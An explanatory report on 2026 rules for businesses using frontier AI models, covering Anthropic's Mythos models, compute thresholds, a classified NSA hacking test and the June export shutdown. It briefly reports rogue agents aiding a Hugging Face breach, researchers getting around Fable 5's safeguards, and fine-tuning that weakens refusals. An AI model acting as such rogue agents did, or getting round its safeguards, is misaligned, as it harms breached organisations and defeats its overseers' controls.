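# Rules for businesses that use frontier AI models: what authorities are developing for enterprise, security and critical infrastructure

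## Why authorities are revising the rules for businesses that use frontier models

The rules for businesses that use frontier models, the most capable AI systems, consist of laws, supervisory expectations and voluntary commitments. They cover how a company may use these models and how it should protect itself when others use them against it. Authorities in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have written much of this guidance since April 2026, but little of it is new law.

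Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Examples include Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a customer. Most businesses pay the company that trained the model for access over the internet. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or making payments, with limited human direction. If a bank stops a payment, for example, a chatbot can draft the letter explaining why, while an agent can release the payment.

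Authorities worry that attackers will use frontier models to break into companies and that companies will lose control of the agents they deploy. Both have already happened in some form, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. The security company CrowdStrike said a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. Rogue agents that OpenAI developed played a part in a breach of Hugging Face, an AI platform.

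### Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator

A company's obligations under these rules depend on its role. A developer trains a model and offers it to others (EU law says "provider"). A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. An infrastructure operator runs something that many people depend on, such as a power grid, a hospital or a payment network. Attackers may use a frontier model against an operator even if it has never bought one, so a water utility that doesn't use AI avoids a deployer's problems but still has to defend against these attacks. A memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), described the danger as one for all companies.

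Many companies hold more than one role. One example is a mid-sized bank with a national US charter and $60 billion in assets. *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, counts those with less than $30 billion as community banks. This bank is therefore too big for the lighter treatment community banks get, though it is far smaller than JPMorgan. It buys access to a frontier model for two jobs. In fraud work, an agent reads alerts about suspicious payments and decides which payments to hold and which to release. In code repair, the model searches the bank's own software for flaws and writes fixes. The bank is a deployer in both jobs. It is also an infrastructure operator because it moves other people's money, whether or not it uses the model.

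### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available because it was so skilled at finding vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use) and writing exploits (code that uses them). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could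 take complete control of the machine. Anthropic said the model found nearly all of these flaws, and developed many of the exploits, without human steering.

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders instead, under the name Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted these organisations to find and repair their own flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

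On 2 June Anthropic extended access from about 50 organisations to about 200. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries barely represented in the first group, including power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In October the company began moving the members into its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for advanced cyber capabilities with fewer automatic blocks.

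Mythos Preview is easy to confuse with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models that Anthropic launched in June and that the US government briefly restricted that month. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* described Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as products of the same underlying model with extra safeguards.

A developer has reasons to describe its own model as formidable, so an outside test is stronger evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take people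 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These results justify weaker claims than the headlines made. The testers had directed the model to attack and given it access to the network. The simulated company had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access, but could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a simulation built around industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the part that involved ordinary office computing.

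That caution is already outdated, because a newer version of Mythos has become the first model to clear all the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster rate.

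### How the risk looked to regulators afterwards

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) first reported the meeting, citing unnamed sources. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed it on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

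Banks have faced hackers for decades, but frontier models change the threat, partly because they make software flaws easier to find. Old flaws stayed harmless because few people could find them, and those people were expensive to hire. Once a model does the searching, the slow step is repair, which means checking each report, writing a patch, and installing it without breaking anything. Anthropic itself now calls this the bottleneck. A bank that fixes flaws monthly is in effect assuming that attackers need longer than a month, and that assumption looks poor.

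A single flaw can also expose a whole sector at once, because many firms run the same operating systems and open-source code. Restricting one model only delays the risk, since Anthropic expected in June that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury said in a joint statement in May that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, faster and at lower cost, and that financial stability was among the things at risk. Business Standard reported that Mythos led the US administration to speed up AI security policy it was already working on.

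Selective access also led European banks and their regulators to complain that they had too little access to Mythos, and to fear that US banks would see later models first.

### The ladder of legal force

Authorities have responded with five main kinds of document. These differ widely in force, and a document's title is a poor guide to what a firm risks by ignoring it.

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. It binds everyone it covers, and violating it can lead to prosecution, fines or a lawsuit. For example, under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, breaking into a computer is a crime whether the intruder types the commands or uses an AI agent.

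A binding regulation is a rule that an agency writes under powers granted by statute. Anyone it covers must follow it, and the agency can penalise those who break it. For example, under the US Export Administration Regulations, a company that ships a controlled technology abroad without the required licence faces civil or criminal penalties.

An order to one company is fully binding, but only on that company. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. His letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Such an order needs a basis in higher-level law, and Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act and a section of the export regulations. The law-firm analysis in Mondaq's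 *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* called it novel to treat access to a model as an export. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), so the theory that access is an export remains largely untested.

Supervisory guidance is an authority's published view of good practice, or of how it will apply existing rules. A firm does not break the law merely by departing from it. For example, Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) described the OCC's 4 November framework on banks' use of AI as a resource for examiners, not a source of enforceable standards.

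A voluntary commitment covers only those who make it. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six developers and chip companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, promising internal controls and outside audits. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) noted that companies that break such promises could still face claims for unfair or deceptive practices. They could also face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, if a listed company's conduct makes its public promise materially misleading. The firm also expected commitments to influence supply contracts, insurance terms and courts' ideas of reasonable care, where they could affect companies that never signed.

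### Executive orders and the term "Super Intelligence"

A US executive order does not fit neatly on this ladder, because the president uses it to direct federal agencies and it usually affects businesses only through what those agencies then do. The 2 June order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to develop a voluntary framework for early government access to models and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

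Executive Order 14434, signed on 29 September, mostly changes terminology. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the same day. For now, the new term keeps the existing statutory definition of AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarised that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The term therefore doesn't indicate a level of capability, and it arguably covers a bank's spam filter. A compliance officer who sees "Super Intelligence" in a bulletin should read it as "AI" and check which kinds of AI the bulletin covers.

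The order places no obligation on private companies and does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can adopt. In November Trump said that the SEC would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) explains that SEC staff could issue guidance and question companies whose filings say "AI". A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking, with an analysis of costs and benefits, and could face a free-speech challenge in court.

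### Why guidance can still move a bank

Most companies can set guidance aside, but a bank cannot, because its supervisor continually examines it and can require changes. This supervision rests on a broad legal duty to run the bank safely and soundly. Guidance shows how examiners are likely to interpret that duty and what they might consider an unsafe practice. When an examiner finds a serious weakness, the OCC can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to correct, and it can escalate to enforcement if problems persist. The legal basis for that action is the unsafe practice rather than a departure from the guidance.

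American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* goes further, arguing that regulators fully expected banks to follow the 2011 guidance on models, whatever its label. It cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, that the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That finding doesn't prove the point, because the Act defines a rule so widely that an agency document can qualify, and so have to go before Congress, without binding any bank. The article's prediction that examiners will keep asking about language models, even where the guidance doesn't cover them, is more plausible.

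The force of guidance also depends on who leads the supervisory agency. In October 2025 the OCC announced that it would stop criticising community banks solely for how often, or how broadly, they validate their risk models. Its more recent enforcement policy, summarised in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, focuses on material problems. The policy allows action against a large or complex bank over practices that the agency would let pass at a community bank, so the $60 billion bank cannot count on the same leniency.

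### The authorities that one bank meets

Of the bank's regulators, the OCC visits most often. The Federal Reserve supervises the bank's parent company, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures its deposits. Khaleej Times reported that by October all three agencies were asking banks of every size what limits their AI agents have, who approves the agents' actions, and whether staff can trace a decision afterwards and shut the system down. The agencies were still gathering information and had not yet said what the answers should be. They will probably be more interested in the fraud agent than in the code repair, at least at first, because Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) listed systems that release fraud holds among the uses that may draw closer attention.

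The June executive order requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The bank can choose whether to join.

The bank has no dealings with the Commerce Department over its choice of model, yet that department could have done it the most immediate harm. On 12 June, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. If the bank had just moved its fraud work to Fable 5, it would have lost the system that night, even though it had broken no rule and received no letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers as well as developers to consider whether they need nationality controls on who uses their AI.

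A bank that operates abroad answers to more supervisors. A London subsidiary would answer to the FCA and the Bank of England, which said in a joint statement with the Treasury that they were not setting new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) nonetheless read the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. If the bank also owned a euro-area lender directly supervised by the European Central Bank, that lender would fall under the deadline the central bank set in July, which gave lenders until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled attacks, including better back-up and recovery.

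## Which models count as frontier models

Several of the rules for frontier models apply only above a threshold, which authorities define differently. In ordinary use, "frontier" is a moving benchmark, as the Center for American Progress think-tank article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out, so the class changes with every major release. Legislators in the EU, California and New York wanted a measure that developers could calculate, so they chose the amount of computation used in training. The White House chose measured skill at hacking and keeps the measure secret.

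| Rule | What puts a model in the class | Further test for the fullest duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations creates a presumption; the European Commission can also designate a model | None | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations | Developer and affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | January 2026 |
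| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) finds that its cyber capability passes a classified threshold | None published | June 2026 |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly twice the EU threshold, so the EU presumption would apply, but less than a fifth of the American threshold, so neither state law would cover the model.

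The EU calls this class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model legally qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and compute above a threshold only creates a presumption that it does. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) still gave the EU threshold as 10^25 in August. A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after weighing evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users.

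The state laws leave less room for dispute. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. A developer becomes a "large frontier developer", with additional duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

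New York's definitions, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), are nearly identical to California's. The governor signed this version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. In the legislature's first version, a large developer was one that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test.

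The change matters for start-ups, which can raise the money for a frontier training run long before they earn $500 million a year. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $200 million. New York's first version would have treated a start-up that spent this much as a large developer, but the present laws treat it as a frontier developer with lighter duties. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies and raised the revenue threshold during the bill's passage to answer opponents.

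Compute is a useful measure because developers have to book chips in advance, so they know the figure before training starts. De Mooy nonetheless calls it a screen rather than a definition of risk, with good reason. A developer can plan a training run to finish just under the threshold. Better algorithms produce the same capabilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold covers fewer dangerous models each year. A little extra training can also add a capability without raising the total much.

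From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, which partly addresses the problem of its threshold becoming outdated. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can change the threshold.

### The classified test for a "covered frontier model"

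Section 3(a) of the June executive order, as published in the Federal Register, gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) two tasks. They must develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and decide how high a model has to score to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still under development. The order's voluntary arrangement for early government access applies to models with this designation.

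The order's test covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. California's law covers biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks, but only for models above its compute threshold.

Agencies turned the order into a framework, which the White House reviewed with selected companies on 4 August but did not publish. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' sources said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If the report is right, the framework is narrower than the order, which does not exempt open models.

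The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that in its reply of 30 October, the government listed a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, but withheld every page, partly on national security grounds. The government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) listed the framework's coverage as still unknown in mid-October.

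There is a case for some secrecy. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. According to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, leaving the definition to the agencies preserves flexibility but makes it unclear where the threshold lies. A capability test also directly measures the hacking ability that authorities fear, so it can cover a cheaply trained model that can hack and exclude a huge one that can't.

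This makes planning harder. Hickok expects participating developers to learn their own models' scores, but many security staff at infrastructure companies to learn nothing. According to a comment in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers may not know whether the model they are training is covered. The $60 billion bank is in a worse position because it cannot look up whether the model behind its fraud agent is covered or predict whether the next version will be, and its supplier may not be allowed to tell it.

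Nobody outside the government can check the result either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already do classified work and take no money from developers, assess the standards. This would make the test more accurate but would not help customers plan.

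De Mooy proposes that the government publicly state which kinds of capability trigger a review but keep the detailed tests secret. US export controls have worked this way for decades, with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, and classified methods of assessment. The approach looks workable for AI, since the UK's AI Security Institute already publishes how models score on hacking exercises without giving attackers a usable exploit.

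### Whether every new version should count

Developers release new versions often, and the agencies have to decide which ones to designate as frontier models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote that the framework should reach only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*. Incremental versions of existing models would be exempt, so government testers would not spend weeks on a slightly faster edition of a model they have already examined, and developers could release it without waiting.

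Sacks's reading is not in the order. The order calls for a capability threshold, and a model above that threshold is still above it after a minor update. The NSA may also prefer a broader definition. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported the agency's interest in August. Having access to a model is different from designating it as a frontier model, but an agency that wants access to all models is unlikely to favor a narrow test.

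Several small improvements can also add up to a large one, even if no single release looks like a marked step. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, as the UK institute estimated in February, a developer that releases a version every two months will improve each one by about a third. After six months, the model will be almost two and a half times as capable. Measuring each version against the last one the government reviewed, rather than its immediate predecessor, would fix this.

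A step-change rule that compared new models only with the best in the field would not cover a second developer's model that merely caught up with the leader's, even if it was a leap over that developer's earlier models. Such a model would still give attackers another company to steal the same level of capability from.

### A small model built for hacking

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of the American one. Neither state law would cover such a model, even if it were then specialised in finding and exploiting software flaws. That specialisation might also take it outside the definition of a foundation model, if its output were no longer general.

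In the EU, the Commission could in theory designate the model despite its size, but only if it is a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat 10^23 operations as a sign that a model which generates language is general-purpose, but exclude models that can do only a narrow task. A model that can still chat and write essays could therefore count as general-purpose, while one that can only attack software probably could not. To designate a model of the first kind, the Commission would still have to show that skill in one field makes it equivalent to the most advanced models.

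The first version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to covering the hacking model because it included some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's capabilities. According to Hunton's summary, this distillation clause applied when the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. The final Act omits it, but even the first version would not have covered the hacking model, which would cost only about $1 million to train at the chip prices assumed above.

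California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may require another law.

The NSA's benchmark is the only one of these tests designed to measure what makes the model dangerous, but it is doubtful that it would catch the model in practice. Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report that the vetting would concentrate on US developers' top products and exempt lower-cost software. "State-of-the-art" could mean the best at hacking or the best overall, and the second meaning would exclude a model that specializes in hacking. The framework is also voluntary, and a criminal group that builds its own hacking model will not submit it for vetting.

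### An open-weight model that a company runs itself

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run the model. The compute tests are the same for open and closed models, so a large enough open-weight model is a frontier model in California and falls under the EU presumption. If the bank downloads such a model and runs it on its own servers to repair code, the bank does not become a frontier developer, because under both state laws, only whoever trained the model has that status.

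New York's Act may still concern the bank's lawyers because it sets daily penalties for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Act never defines "large frontier model", but only large frontier developers have to file the statement, so the penalties probably do not apply to a company that only runs someone else's model.

Some developers exclude the EU from the distribution of their open models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that still builds such a model into a system and puts that system on the EU market can count as the model's provider. The bank should therefore read the licence before its euro-area lender uses the model.

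The US framework reportedly leaves out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported an explicit statement that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. This excludes the strongest Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a scheme for cooperation before release was never suited to these models, and that restrictions on their use were a separate fight.

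The exemption has both benefits and drawbacks for American developers of open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, found that they were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Such apparent approval would be a poor reason for the bank to choose a closed model, because open models are left out of the covered class on the basis of how they were released, regardless of how well they can hack.

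### A business that fine-tunes a frontier model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. A bank might do this so that its fraud agent recognises the bank's own payment codes. Under EU law, fine-tuning can make a company the provider of an AI model, though few companies would think of it as building one.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The 200-billion-parameter model described earlier took 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so its threshold is 6 × 10^24. If the bank fine-tunes the whole model on 500 million tokens of alerts and case notes, it uses 6 × 10^20 operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold.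 The bank would need about 5 trillion tokens to cross it.

Developers of closed models often keep their compute figures private. When a modifier cannot find or estimate the figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models. The bank's compute is far below both. If it had exceeded the threshold, its duties as a provider would have covered only its modification.

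This is convenient for businesses, but training on a few hundred examples can be enough to weaken a model's refusals to help with an attack, and that takes too little compute to reach any threshold. De Mooy would therefore have authorities look for material changes after training. The bank also can't rely on the one-third test alone, because the AI Act has a separate rule for AI systems. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can become the provider of that system without training anything.

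The state laws lead to the same result for the bank, but for a different reason. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* treats the compute count as cumulative, so a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute to train the model. The natural reading is that only the bank's own 6 × 10^20 operations count. The bank needs that reading because the revenue test would not protect it. The $500 million threshold includes income from outside AI, and a bank that earns 5% a year on $60 billion of assets takes in $3 billion.

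That reading can also leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25. The total passes 10^26, but neither company has used that much. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for those who modify models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The model in this example would not have qualified, because the original model was not covered. The bank would have used 1/50,000 of the threshold amount.

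The executive order does not mention modified models, so it leaves open whether the NSA's designation carries over to the bank's fine-tuned copy of a covered model. This has little practical effect while the copy stays inside the bank, since the early-access arrangement is voluntary and concerns models that a developer plans to release to others. It would matter more if the bank sold its tuned fraud model to smaller banks. Under Sacks's reading, getting better at recognizing payment codes would not count as a step in cyber capability. That would not hold for a code-repair model that the bank had trained to find flaws, because a model that gets better at finding flaws to repair usually gets better at finding flaws to attack as well.

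## Government control over release and customer access

The US government has two ways to affect when a business gets a new frontier model. Officials can ask the developer for early access and a staged release, and the developer may refuse. The Commerce Department can also forbid access under export law, and a company that disobeys faces criminal penalties. In June 2026 the administration did both within two weeks, and developers have since had reason to wonder what would happen if they refused a request.

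### Early access under the June order

Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. The answer depends on the NSA's classified test of hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order makes the government's access subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

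The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release, so a developer that plans to give partners a model on 1 March would give the government access on 30 January at the earliest. General release comes later, on a date the order does not set. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* noted that the order puts no limit on the partners' head start and does not make clear whether the government's own access ends after the 30 days. In principle, a model could stay with the government and a few partners indefinitely. If the $60 billion bank is not a partner, it cannot work out from the order when it will be able to buy the model.

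An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review. According to Just Security, press reports described the cut to 30 days as critical to winning over a sceptical industry. A developer that releases a new version every two months would have had its next version ready before a 90-day review of the previous one ended.

The order does not define "trusted partner" or give criteria for choosing one, beyond the aims of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A separate provision directs CISA to help infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. The $60 billion bank exceeds the OCC's size limit for community banks but is too small to expect an invitation. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early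 to improve their chances of selection, which is sensible but favours companies with lobbyists. A bank that the government turned down could not sue under the order, because it creates no enforceable rights.

Early access has to be limited to selected customers, because defenders only get a head start if attackers have to wait. The selection criteria don't have to be secret, though, because an attacker would learn very little from reading them.

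The order's main reassurance to developers is section 3(c), under which nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model ten days later without breaching the order. In any case, the president could not have created a licensing system by order without a statute authorising it.

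Reactions to section 3(c) differed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) regretted that the section ruled out an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, just as the order set up the kind of capability test such a regulator would need. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the rejection of mandatory licensing, but warned in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right* (2026) that classified benchmarks and federal determinations could still become gatekeeping that favours established developers.

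### A finished framework that nobody has published

The agencies finished the framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House also did not disclose when companies would start using the framework.

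Accounts differ on how much the developers knew. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans as saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. The Croatian news site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, relaying Axios, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Both accounts can be true if the companies saw a draft but not the final text. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

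The text had not been published by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the government was still withholding every page at the end of October. There has been no sign of publication since.

This secrecy disadvantages developers the White House did not brief. Semafor noted that they would have to decide whether to join the scheme without having read its terms. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups on both the left and the right wanted the text published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Customers cannot find out much either. According to DiMolfetta, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part when he discussed the programme in August. The bank would have to ask its supplier, which may have signed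 a confidentiality agreement.

### The June shutdown, by date

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its restricted Mythos 5 model. Its safeguards passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026).

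At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing a licence requirement for foreign users, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, another US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users, so it switched off both models for everyone. It told customers that day that its other models were still available, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

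Negotiations began at once. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The next day Anthropic's senior technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also attended.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the weaker model that ordinary businesses had used, so those businesses still had no access to it.

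OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for this limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July, according to Axios reporting that the Center for American Progress cited.

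The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access from the next day. In the letter lifting the controls, described by Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

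### How strong was the security case?

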